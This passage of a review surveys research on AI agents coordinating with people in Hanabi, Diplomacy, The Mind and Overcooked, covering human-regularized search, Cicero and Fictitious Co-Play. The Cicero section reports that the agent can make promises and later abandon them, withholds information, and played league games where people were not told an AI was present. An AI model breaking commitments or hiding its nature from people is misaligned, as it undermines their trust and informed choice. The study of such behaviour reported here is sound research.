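To settle the matter, researchers would need to know what people do in the positions that arise in the agent's own games. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) partly addresses this with The Mind, a game in which two players must lay down their cards in ascending order without seeing each other's hands. People and language models play with the same set of rule-based partners, so the researchers can compare how the two groups respond to a given partner, whatever course the game takes.

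### Good partners that play differently

The best response to the clone is the benchmark's clearest case of a good partner that doesn't act as people do. It averaged 19.41 with the proxies but predicted only 25% of people's moves, and its loss was far worse than that of random guessing. A best response built with the full dataset scored 22.59, almost the same as the proxies, and its loss was 5.00.

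The losses probably exaggerate the difference. Training for reward tends to produce a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one move, like the overconfident agent in the two-move example. Human games also contain positions that a best response would rarely reach, so its odd choices there may be weak evidence of how it plays with its own partner. The 25% accuracy is harder to explain away, although players in Hanabi often have several sensible moves.

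The best response also had an advantage in this test because it trained with a clone of hanab.live players, and the proxies are derived from such clones. Its score shows that an agent can play very well with that kind of partner without playing like it, but not that it would play well with a person who plays differently from the clone.

Off-belief learning is a less clear-cut case. It uses no human games and trains an agent to take hints at face value before it learns to read more into them. The agent's loss of 1.33 is much lower than that of any other agent trained without human games, so it may have learned to play somewhat as people do.

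Another measure supports this. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how far Hanabi players rely on more than the literal content of hints. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the hints and the visible cards. In one of their examples, this information leaves eight equally likely possibilities for a card, three of which would fit on the stacks, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8. The convention gap is the predicted failure rate minus the actual one. If the gap is large, the partner's choice of hints must have conveyed something extra.

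| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people on hanab.live | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

In off-belief learning, each level learns to interpret the play of the level below, and the benchmark used level 4. By this measure, the higher levels rely on implied meaning almost as much as people do. The gap doesn't show that these levels and people rely on the same meanings, though, because two self-play agents with a private code would also have a large gap.

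Kantack's experiment, unlike the benchmark and these off-belief figures, involved people as partners. In 2021, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held a contest for agents that play Hanabi with people. Each of 21 people played two games with each of seven agents. Kantack's agent won with an average score of 16.5, about four points ahead of an off-belief learning agent.

Kantack's agent rates every possible move on 12 factors, such as the chance that the move puts down a playable card. It multiplies each factor by a weight, adds up the results and takes the move with the highest total. If a successful play has a weight of 1 and a safe discard has a weight of 0.1, the agent plays a card with a 50% chance of being playable, which scores 0.5, rather than make a discard that is certain to be safe, which scores 0.1.

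The weights determine the style of play. Kantack recorded 376 of their own decisions in Hanabi and searched for the weights that best reproduced them. The resulting clone agreed with 64.2% of the decisions. Kantack then searched for the weights that scored highest with the clone as a partner, which produced the agent that won the contest. Some of its weights differ greatly from the clone's. The two sets of weights are comparable because both give an ordinary misplay a weight of −1.

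| Factor | Clone of the author | Agent trained with the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding a card that is not the last of its kind | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| The partner plays a playable card | 1.5 | 10 |
| Giving a hint that singles out an unplayable card | 0 | −5 |
| Playing a card that the partner singled out | 3 | 1.5 |

Kantack suggests that the agent discards more so that the person needs to discard less, because the agent is the better judge of what to throw away. People fairly often point out a card that can't be played, which the agent avoids doing. It is also less likely to play a card just because its partner pointed to it. So it started as an imitation of a person and improved by making up for that person's weaknesses.

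The contest did not include the clone, so the result doesn't show how much of the score came from departing from human play. Kantack also suggests that the agent may be a better teammate than another person, but that comparison came from only two people.

Fukushima and colleagues reanalyzed older games that give a more direct comparison. In them, 228 people played 2,040 games, each with one of three rule-based agents chosen at random. The agent called Outer gave informative hints without taking into account what the person would do with them. Intentional chose its hints to prompt a particular action from the person. Full did the same and also treated the person's hints as signals to play or discard, as experienced players do.

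When people played with Outer, 34.4% of their plays failed, compared with 17.6% with Intentional and 14.4% with Full, although they took similar literal risks with all three. People evidently did better with agents that hinted for a purpose. They had the highest average score with Intentional (12.1, against 2.9 with Outer), even though it played its own cards very differently from a person. Only four of its 4,979 plays carried any literal risk, compared with about 65% of people's plays in these games. Full took risks on people's hints, and 15.4% of its plays failed.

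So an agent can benefit from playing like people in one part of its play (here, choosing hints that people can use) and unlike them in another. A single prediction-loss figure averages over both parts. The scores are rough evidence because two participants supplied more than half of the human plays.

### Language models as partners

Language models learn from human text, which includes rules, strategy guides and discussions of games. They may therefore have learned human conventions without training on recorded games. Dizdarević and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, by describing each position in words and asking it for a move.

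DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points with the two-player proxies, and 9.91 when the prompt also explained the basic H-group conventions, such as which card a hint refers to when it touches several. The median was zero both times. With three players, the model averaged 14.38 without the conventions and 14.62 with them, more than any other agent that kept to the data limit. Each of these results comes from 100 games instead of 1,000, and the model did not take the prediction test, so there is no measure of how human-like its moves were. The rules prompt printed for the three-player game also mistakenly lists three hint tokens and eight lives instead of eight hint tokens and three lives.

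The gain from 5.43 to 9.91 suggests that the model either hadn't learned the conventions or wasn't using them. But the conventions alone were not enough for it to play well.

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had 17 language models play Hanabi with copies of themselves. The best averaged roughly 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in two-player games, but this can't be compared directly with its score with the proxies, because Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after a third mistake.

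Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 with copies of itself and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams that mixed the two scored in between. Self-play agents from separate training runs usually do far worse with each other than with the partners they trained with. The language models probably avoid this because they were all trained on human text, or because they mostly stick to the literal meaning of hints. All of these models have since been superseded.

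Fukushima and colleagues' results favour the second explanation. They paired newer models, including GPT-5.4, with a version of Full for 50 games each. GPT-5.4 played a card that was certain to fit on 96–97% of its plays, compared with 42% for pairs of people on hanab.live. But its hints conveyed more than their literal content, since Full's plays failed 18.7% of the time, against a risk of 43.3% if the hints were taken literally. The model was therefore closer to people in giving hints than in acting on them. These games used one style of prompt and stopped after 30 rounds, so they are weak evidence about full games.

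*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar mixture in the Hint-Guess game, where one player shows a card to tell another which card to pick. In three of the four kinds of situation, every model always gave the hint that people would give, and most failures came in the fourth, which combines two kinds of clue. The models also did poorly at a small version of Hanabi.

None of these Hanabi tests had language models play with people, but several 2026 studies did so in other games. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), 40 students and faculty played 82 games of a conquest game in which players negotiate. In each game, one person faced three language models from a group that included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.2. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with a model in the person's seat, to compare how people and models negotiate. *Evaluating Generative Models as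 Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (2026) had people work on a colour-matching task with GLM-4.6, chosen because pairs of its copies finished the task most often (97.9% of the time). That is a self-play score, so it is a doubtful guide to how well the model works with people.

*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) asked people which agent seemed most human. Fifteen participants played in teams against three kinds of agent in a combat game. One used a language model to plan and reinforcement learning to carry out the plan, another used reinforcement learning alone, and the third followed hand-written rules.

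| Agent | Participants who found it most human-like | Games it won against people |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reinforcement learning | 60% | 25.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 33.3% | 1.1% |
| Hand-written rules | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The hybrid won the most games and seemed the most human, but of the other two agents, the one that seemed more human won far fewer games. None of the three got an average human-likeness rating above neutral. The wins were against people, so they measure an agent's skill as an opponent, not as a partner. Participants said that an agent seemed more human when it appeared to adapt to them, which is different from making the moves they would have made.

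## Agents held close to human play in Diplomacy and Hanabi

A behavior clone moves much as people do but plays badly, while a best response to a clone plays well but moves less like people. Researchers at Meta built agents that fall between the two. These agents look for moves that earn reward but are penalized for departing from a model of human play. Researchers can vary the size of the penalty to see how an agent's score changes as its play becomes less human.

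### DORA, an agent with no human model

DORA had no such penalty and learned Diplomacy entirely by self-play, as *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes. An action in Diplomacy is a full set of orders, one for each of a player's units, and there are often too many possible sets to list. So one of DORA's two neural networks proposes a short list of plausible actions for each player, and the other estimates how good a position is for each player. On each turn, DORA looks one turn ahead, works out an approximate equilibrium among the listed actions, and plays its own part in it. The networks learn from the results, and the next training games use the improved networks.

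In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players and averaged 78% after a correction for luck. This was expected, since self-play should work well in a two-player zero-sum game. In the full game, one DORA agent playing with six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, averaged 11.0%, below the even share of 14.3%. One SearchBot among six DORA agents averaged only 1.1%. DORA also did badly with a version of itself from a separate training run. One agent from the first run averaged 7.5% among six from the second, and one from the second averaged 3.2% among six from the first.

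These results suggest that the agents in each training run settled on their own conventions. In Diplomacy, a support order works only if it matches the supported move exactly. If Germany supports a French move from Burgundy to Belgium but France attacks from Picardy instead, the support is wasted. Either attack would have been fine if both players had expected it.

Starting from human play keeps an agent closer to it, but the agent can still drift away during training. A variant of DORA began with networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained network to propose actions during training. Its average score was 36.3% in games with six SearchBots. But Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that this variant predicted only 37.8% of the orders in human games, compared with 29.1% for DORA.

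### How piKL works

Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, begins with a behavior clone, which they call the anchor policy and write as $\tau$. Let $u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ be the value that player $i$ can expect from following policy $\pi_i$ while the other players follow $\pi_{-i}$. piKL assumes that each player maximizes

$$\mathcal{U}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

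The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the player follows the clone exactly, and it grows as the player puts more probability on actions that people rarely choose. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

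On each turn of Diplomacy, piKL takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from the clone and then repeats a short calculation many times. In each round, every player draws an action from its current policy and works out what each of its own listed actions would have earned against the actions the others drew. The average of these earnings so far is $Q(a)$. The player's policy for round $t$ is then

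$$\pi^t(a) \propto \exp\left\{\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right\}$$

where $\propto$ means that the player scales the results so that they add up to 1. The temperature $\kappa$ keeps the early choices varied and shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Jacob and colleagues prove that the players' average policies approach an equilibrium of the modified game, in which each player does as well as it can against the others after paying the penalty.

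When the temperature reaches zero, the formula becomes

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

so the player starts from the human probability of each action and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the action's value. Suppose there are two moves. People choose the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, but the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the second move has a weight of $0.1 \times e^{1} = 0.27$ and the first keeps its weight of 0.9, so the player chooses the second move with probability $0.27/1.17$, or 23%.

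| $\lambda$ | Probability of the second move |
|---|---|
| No limit (the clone itself) | 10% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| Close to 0 | nearly 100% |

The human probabilities still affect the player's choices at low values of $\lambda$. If people chose the second move only once in 10,000 games, a player with $\lambda = 0.25$ would choose it about 0.5% of the time, even though it is the better move.

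The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the values, which in Diplomacy are shares of the final score between 0 and 1. If one action is worth two percentage points more than another, piKL multiplies its weight relative to the other by 1.22 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and by about 485 million at $\lambda = 0.001$.

Jacob and colleagues measured how accurately each agent predicted people's orders in 226 games of no-press Diplomacy, and how well it scored in 700 games with six copies of the clone. At $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted people as accurately as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. At $\lambda = 0.001$, it was less human-like than the clone, but its score was about 5% higher and its accuracy about 6% higher than those of search without a penalty. So a small penalty for departing from human play raised the score, at least with partners and rivals built from human games.

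The clone is also not always the most human-like agent. Jacob and colleagues added planning to a clone of chess players rated about 1900 on Lichess, while keeping its play close to the original clone's. This raised the share of these players' moves that it predicted from 53.2% to 54.3%. This is likely because people plan ahead and a clone doesn't, so some planning makes it more like them as well as stronger.

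### Modelling many kinds of player

With a single $\lambda$, piKL treats all players as equally strong and keeps the agent as close to human play as it keeps the others. Bakhtin and colleagues changed both in DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). In each round of the calculation, DiL-piKL draws a $\lambda$ for each player at random from a set, so the agent expects a mixture of people, some who follow the usual human choices and some who play for value. The agent then chooses its own action with a low $\lambda$.

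In the two-move example, suppose the other player is equally likely to have $\lambda = 10$ or $\lambda = 0.25$. The agent expects that player to choose the second move about 48% of the time, halfway between 11% at $\lambda = 10$ and 86% at $\lambda = 0.25$. An agent that plays at $\lambda = 0.25$ would itself choose that move 86% of the time in the same position.

Several familiar agents are special cases of this arrangement.

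| $\lambda$ the agent assumes for others | $\lambda$ the agent plays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Behavior clone |
| Very high | 0 | Best response to the clone |
| 0 | 0 | Equilibrium with no pull towards human play |
| A mixture | Low | DiL-piKL |

Bakhtin and colleagues argue that the mixture should beat a plain best response because the clone blunders more than people do. An agent that trains with the clone learns to count on those blunders and misjudges positions that a person would defend correctly.

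The agent Diplodocus learned by the same kind of self-play as DORA, with DiL-piKL in place of DORA's equilibrium calculation. It started from networks trained on human games. Its anchor policy, which was trained to imitate human play in about 46,000 games from webdiplomacy.net, stayed fixed. Of its two versions, Diplodocus-Low used $\lambda$ values of 0.0001 and 0.1 during training, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1.

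In actual games, both versions assumed that the other players' values of $\lambda$ ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1, and used 0.0001 to choose their own actions after the first turn. At that value the agent is almost free to depart from human play, since an action that people choose one-ninth as often as another needs to be worth only about 0.02 percentage points more to be equally likely. Human play influences Diplodocus mainly through its predictions of other players, the actions it considers and its judgement of positions, and only slightly through its final choice.

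### The Diplodocus tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one of their opponents was an agent but not which one. The organizers paid the players by the hour to give them less reason to collude. Four agents played 50 games each. The ranks in the table are among the 43 people and agents who played at least five games, and are based on Elo, a rating that accounts for the strength of the opposition and the starting country.

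| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to a clone | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Two people had higher averages than either Diplodocus agent, but one played two games and the other only one. The standard errors were about four points, so the order of the top three agents is uncertain, but all three were well ahead of DORA.

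The researchers measured the agents throughout training on their scores in games with six copies of a human-like search agent and on how accurately they predicted moves in about 630 human games. Diplodocus-High's score rose substantially while its accuracy stayed high. DORA and a variant that started from networks trained on human games moved further from human play during training and did far worse on both measures. The penalty mattered more in training than during play. When the team used DiL-piKL only to choose moves, with networks trained just to imitate people, the agent did no better in a mixed group of agents than one using ordinary search.

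Among agents trained by self-play, the human-like ones scored higher. The best-response agent is a partial exception, because it scored 23% with no limit on its own play during training. It still learned from human games through the clones it trained with, so modeling people's moves may matter more than making similar moves.

Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three Diplomacy experts to review games without knowing which agent had played in them. Each expert saw seven games by each agent, and no two experts saw the same games.

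| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest agent | Low | High | Low |
| Most human-like agent | High | High | Low |
| Preferred ally | Low | High | Low |

All three experts preferred a Diplodocus agent as an ally. Expert 1 considered Diplodocus-High the most human-like of the four agents, calling it boring, "but a human nonetheless". It was also the agent they least wanted to work with, because it seemed "very much in it for itself". They preferred Diplodocus-Low partly because its reasons for changing sides seemed predictable, though they noted that this might make it exploitable.

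The experts also disagreed about Diplodocus-Low. Expert 1 thought it was exceptional, and Expert 2 thought it was very weak. They may have seen very different games, so their opinions are better evidence of what players look for in an ally than of how good each agent is.

### What a Diplomacy score measures

In Diplomacy, unlike in Overcooked, a higher score for the agent means a lower average score for the people playing with it. When Diplodocus-High averaged 27%, the six people in its games averaged about 12%. People scored higher with DORA, the agent that coordinated worst, averaging 14.5% to its 13%.

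An agent might score well in Diplomacy because people cooperate with it, because it exploits them, or because it handles its units better than they do, and there were signs of all three in the tournament.

Skill alone doesn't seem to be enough, because DORA's method beat top players in two-player Diplomacy but not in the full game. Expert 1 found that DORA offered sensible support but misjudged what people would do, for example by repeatedly expecting Russia not to attack. Expert 3 thought it attacked too many players at once and annoyed them.

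Exploitation probably explains much of the best response's 23%. Two experts rated its cooperation as poor. Expert 2 thought it succeeded mostly when its neighbours made severe mistakes, and Expert 3 saw it support other players in taking its own centers. Expert 1 admired some of its signals but noticed that it offered help to everyone at once, so nobody could tell whom it wanted as an ally. An agent that learned from a clone might well do this if the clone accepted help regardless of who else was getting it.

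Cooperation may have helped the Diplodocus agents more. Expert 3 saw both of them match their support to other players' moves and signal alliances as people do. Expert 1 agreed about Diplodocus-Low but thought that Diplodocus-High put little effort into cooperating and profited from others' mistakes. Yet the two agents' scores were almost equal, so the scores don't reflect what Expert 1 thought was a large difference in cooperation.

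A researcher could separate these explanations by recording how often people supported the agent's units, how often it attacked players who had just helped it, and how its allies finished. Anonymity may also have affected the results. It stopped people from ganging up on the agent, but Bakhtin and colleagues point out that knowing how others play is a large part of deciding whom to trust. Even if the agent had betrayed its allies in every game, the people it played with could not have known about the earlier betrayals.

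An agent's results also depend on its opponents. DORA and SearchBot, for example, each did badly among copies of the other. If most Diplomacy players had learned from DORA, DORA would be the human-compatible agent and Diplodocus might not be.

### Cicero, an agent that negotiates

In ordinary Diplomacy, players talk privately before each turn, and nothing binds them to what they say. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an agent for this version of the game that combines piKL with a language model fine-tuned on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games.

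The two parts connect through an "intent", a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it is writing to. The language model learned to write messages that fit a given intent. If the planned actions include Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the message might ask for that support. Filters then remove many messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's position.

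Messages also affect Cicero's planning because the clone that serves as its anchor policy takes the conversation into account, so a promise changes its forecast of what the other player will do. In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposes ending a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and it pulls back its own. If England refuses, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and stays to defend. If England offers to leave only in exchange for two positions, Cicero moves its fleet away but keeps its armies in place, because giving up both positions would leave it exposed.

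For its final choice, Cicero picks the action that maximizes $u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \ln \tau_i(a_i)$, with $\lambda = 0.003$. Under this rule, Cicero will choose an action that people choose one-ninth as often as another if it is worth at least 0.7 percentage points more. It uses larger values of $\lambda$ when predicting other players, which keeps those predictions closer to human habits.

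Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. The website told its users that some games might include AI agents, but nobody told these players that their game included one, and only one of them mentioned afterwards having suspected it.

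Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe Cicero's messages as "largely honest and helpful". Honesty here means that Cicero writes messages to fit the action it currently plans. The team labelled its training messages with a model that had learned only from exchanges in which players seemed truthful. But Cicero revises its plan every time it sends or receives a message, so it can make a promise and later abandon it. It also holds back messages that would give an enemy useful information.

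Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, directly tested Cicero's honesty and persuasiveness. They ran 24 games in which two to four of the seven players were people and the rest were copies of Cicero. The people knew Cicero was playing. On each turn, they entered their planned moves before discussion began, and afterwards they marked any messages, including their own, that they thought were lies.

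Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. People also faced several copies of the same agent, while in the league one Cicero played against six people.

The researchers measured persuasion by counting how often a player made a move they had not planned after another player suggested it. A broken commitment is a move that a player promised but did not make.

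| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke fewer promises than people did, which fits the claim that it is largely honest, but the figures are rough. A program flagged the broken promises, and only about half of the flagged cases in a sample the researchers checked were real. The program also looked only for specific moves, so it missed cases where a player agreed to an alliance and then abandoned it. The persuasion results are more reliable, since about 81% of flagged cases were correct. In those results, people were nearly twice as persuasive as Cicero when talking to other people.

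People trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other, despite its record. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were mostly guessing, since they correctly identified only five lies in messages between people. They also lied more often to Cicero, marking 273 of their own messages to it as lies (about 5%), compared with 45 of their messages to each other (about 2%). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge.

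So Cicero did well in these games with partners who distrusted it, deceived it and rarely took its advice, which points to tactical strength. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, the researchers let only three of the seven copies send messages. The most useful kind of message added 0.2 supply centers (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9) compared with random messages from old games, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. But copies of Cicero already predict each other well, so they may have little to gain from talking. The experiment can't rule out that messages helped Cicero in the league, where people believed they were talking to another person.

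Several studies test newer Diplomacy agents without live human opponents. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model for the no-press game and compares it with Cicero by having one agent play six copies of another. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) scores 16 language models in games with negotiation by adding together how long a model survives, how many centers it holds and how early it wins. Neither measure shows whether a model makes a good ally. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) comes closer to answering that by labelling the persuasive tactics in 4,000 games between people. Building rapport and offering reassurance were among the best predictors of success. The study also has language models reply to messages from these games, but does not test whether models with more human-like tactics would win more.

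### piKL3 in Hanabi

Scores in Hanabi are easier to interpret than scores in a mixed-motive game, because an agent can't gain at its partner's expense. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used piKL at three stages to build a Hanabi agent called piKL3.

The team first trained a clone of human players on about 235,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena, where the average score was 15.88 points. The clone averaged 19.72 when playing with a copy of itself. To represent people of different skill, the team had the clone plan ahead with piKL, using values of $\lambda$ scattered around 1, 2, 5 and 10, and recorded 250,000 new games. These $\lambda$ are much larger than in Diplomacy because moves in Hanabi are valued in points. A second model, trained on the new games and given the $\lambda$ to imitate, averaged 21.81 with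 a copy of itself at $\lambda = 10$ and 22.66 at $\lambda = 1$.

Next, they trained a best response to this range of simulated people, with a small penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) for unusual moves. With this penalty, a move that people make one-ninth as often as another has to score about 0.2 points more to be worth choosing. The penalty matters most when two moves are nearly equal in value, because it then favours the one a person would expect.

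In the last stage, during play, piKL3 simulates the next few steps before each move, because a best response can fail badly in positions that its training partner never produced. The anchor is now the best response instead of the human clone, and a high penalty ($\lambda = 2$) keeps piKL3 close to it unless the simulation predicts a serious mistake.

In the first experiment, 56 people of mixed ability, recruited from sites such as Reddit and BoardGameArena, each played one game with each of three partners in random order. One was a human expert with more than 500 hours of Hanabi, one was piKL3, and one was an ordinary best response to the first clone. Nobody knew who their partner was, and a team that lost all its lives scored zero.

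| Participants | With a human expert | With the best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 2 newcomers | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The human experts had the lowest average score because they did very well with other experts but badly with beginners. Hu, Wu and colleagues suggest that experts easily recognise each other's conventions because their community has settled on a few well-known sets, which beginners may not know. The two agents had learned from a broad mixture of players and did better than the experts with players of intermediate skill.

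Human-likeness therefore has to be relative to a particular group of people. In this sense, an expert is a human-like partner for another expert but not for a beginner. The averages are too uncertain to distinguish piKL3 from the ordinary best response, with standard errors of about 1.3 to 1.5 points for the whole group.

In the second experiment, experts alternated between these two agents for up to 20 games. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 over 113 games and 21.21 with the best response over 111 games ($p = 0.097$). They reached the maximum of 25 points in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with the best response ($p = 0.058$).

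Both differences favour piKL3, but neither reaches the usual threshold for significance. Hu, Wu and colleagues did not have the budget to test the three stages separately. The gain, if it is real, may come from closer imitation of strong players, from the penalty on unusual moves, or from the simulation that catches blunders during play. A gain from the simulation would have little to do with acting like a person.

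## Adapting to unfamiliar partners without human data

Diplodocus and piKL3 learned from large collections of recorded human games, which don't exist for most tasks. Many researchers have therefore trained agents with many simulated partners that play in different ways, hoping that a new person will be enough like some of them. They usually say that a successful agent "adapts" to people, but an agent that plays the same way with everybody can also score well.

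### Adaptability and robustness

An agent in Coordination Ring might watch which way the person circles on the first few trips and then go the same way. This agent is adaptable, because it changes its play to suit its current partner. Another agent might keep to a short stretch near the pots, do the jobs it can reach from there, and step back whenever anyone comes close. This agent is robust, because it works acceptably with people who circle either way, though it behaves the same with all of them.

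Average scores may not distinguish an adaptable agent from a robust one. Suppose the adaptable agent's team earns 20 points in the first minute, while the cooks are still bumping into each other, and 60 points in every later minute. The robust agent's team earns 50 points every minute. In a one-minute game, the robust agent's team wins 50 to 20. After four minutes both teams have 200 points, and the adaptable agent's team leads from then on.

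A record of every move would be more useful. The robust agent also responds to the person's current position, so the test has to vary what the person did earlier. Let the agent's policy be $\pi(a \mid s, \tau)$, where $s$ is the current position and $\tau$ is the game so far. A researcher can put the agent in the same position $s$ after two different histories, one with a clockwise partner and one with an anticlockwise partner. If the agent chooses differently, it has used what it learned about the partner. The researcher can also swap the partner halfway through for one who circles the other way. The adaptable agent's score should drop and then recover, while the robust agent's score should barely change. Simulated partners with fixed habits suit these tests better than people, who also adapt and may raise the score themselves.

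*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a signalling game that shows how much adapting can help. Two agents, Alice and Bob, play 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four signals. Bob sees the signal and guesses the number, earning 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong. Either player can bail out of a round for 0 points. After each round, Bob finds out the number. Every Alice has her own code, and Bob has to play with an Alice he has never met.

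If every one-to-one code is equally likely, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time and loses half a point on average. A Bob who never learns the code can do no better than bail out in every round, which is perfectly robust but scores zero. A Bob who remembers the revealed numbers only needs to bail out the first time he sees each of three signals, because he can work out the fourth by elimination. He finishes with about 13 points out of 16.

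Ni and colleagues trained one agent as a best response to a pool of partners, and built another that identified which kind of partner it faced and switched to a policy specialized for that kind. The two did about equally well with a small pool, but the single best response fell behind as the pool grew, so training with more varied partners does not necessarily make an agent more adaptable. Ni and colleagues suggest that training can get stuck on a policy that does passably with everyone because it is easier to learn than one that identifies its partner.

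### Fictitious Co-Play

The best-known attempt to replace human data with varied training partners is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first train 32 Overcooked agents by self-play in separate runs. The runs differ only in the network's random starting weights, but that is enough for the agents to settle on different conventions, such as which way to move around the kitchen.

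They then save three copies of each agent: one from before training, one from the point where it earns half its final reward, and one from the end. This gives 96 partners, ranging from agents that act at random to experts, and the extra copies require no further training.

Finally, they freeze all 96 and train a new agent with a randomly chosen one in each game. In the report's notation, the new agent $\pi$ maximizes

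$$\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\sum_{c=1}^{3} S(\pi, \rho_{i,c})$$

where $\rho_{i,c}$ is copy $c$ of partner $i$. Frozen partners can't learn, so the new agent has to do all the fitting in. Its network has a memory, so it could work out what sort of partner it has and adjust. But the formula rewards only the average score, and a fixed routine that suits most of the 96 partners would raise the average too.

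Strouse and colleagues compared this agent with three others. One trained by self-play, one in a population of 32 agents that all trained together, and one with a behavior clone, as in Carroll and colleagues' study. They recruited 114 people on Prolific to play 20 one-minute games each, with the agents and kitchens in random order. After every two games, participants reported which of their last two partners they preferred.

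Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made more deliveries on average than teams with any of the other three agents ($p < 0.001$), and did at least as well in each kitchen. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, including the one trained with a human model.

Strouse and colleagues also tested which kind of variety mattered, mostly with simulated partners. One variant used only the 32 finished partners, without their past copies. Another kept the copies and also varied the partners' network designs. The table gives the average number of deliveries in a 540-step game.

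| Test partner | Full method | Without past copies | With varied networks | Varied networks, no past copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without past copies, the score with the human proxy fell by more than half. People also scored significantly lower with that version than with the full one. So the agent needed practice with clumsy partners as well as exposure to the 32 sets of conventions.

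The last row suggests why. An untrained partner contributes almost nothing, so an agent that makes 8.6 deliveries with one must be doing nearly all the cooking wherever the kitchen allows it. People in the trial spent much of their time standing still, which fully trained self-play partners seldom do. Practice with weak partners may have taught the agent to keep working when its partner doesn't. That habit is robust, but it doesn't require the agent to adapt to its partner.

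The evidence on movement and pots is similarly ambiguous. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved on 35% of steps, more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. One participant complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way", while others knew to go round. In kitchens with two pots, Strouse and colleagues measured the difference between each pot's share of a player's cooking, where 0 means equal use and 1 means the player used only one. The agent scored 0.11, a split of about 55.5% to 44.5%, and people scored 0.14. The other agents strongly favoured one pot.

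Strouse and colleagues call the other agents' habit non-adaptive. That seems right, but an even split doesn't show that the Fictitious Co-Play agent was adapting. It might have chosen whichever pot the person was neglecting, or it might have alternated regardless of what the person did. Comparing its choices after the person used the top pot with its choices after the person used the bottom one would distinguish these possibilities.

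### Breadth of training as the explanation

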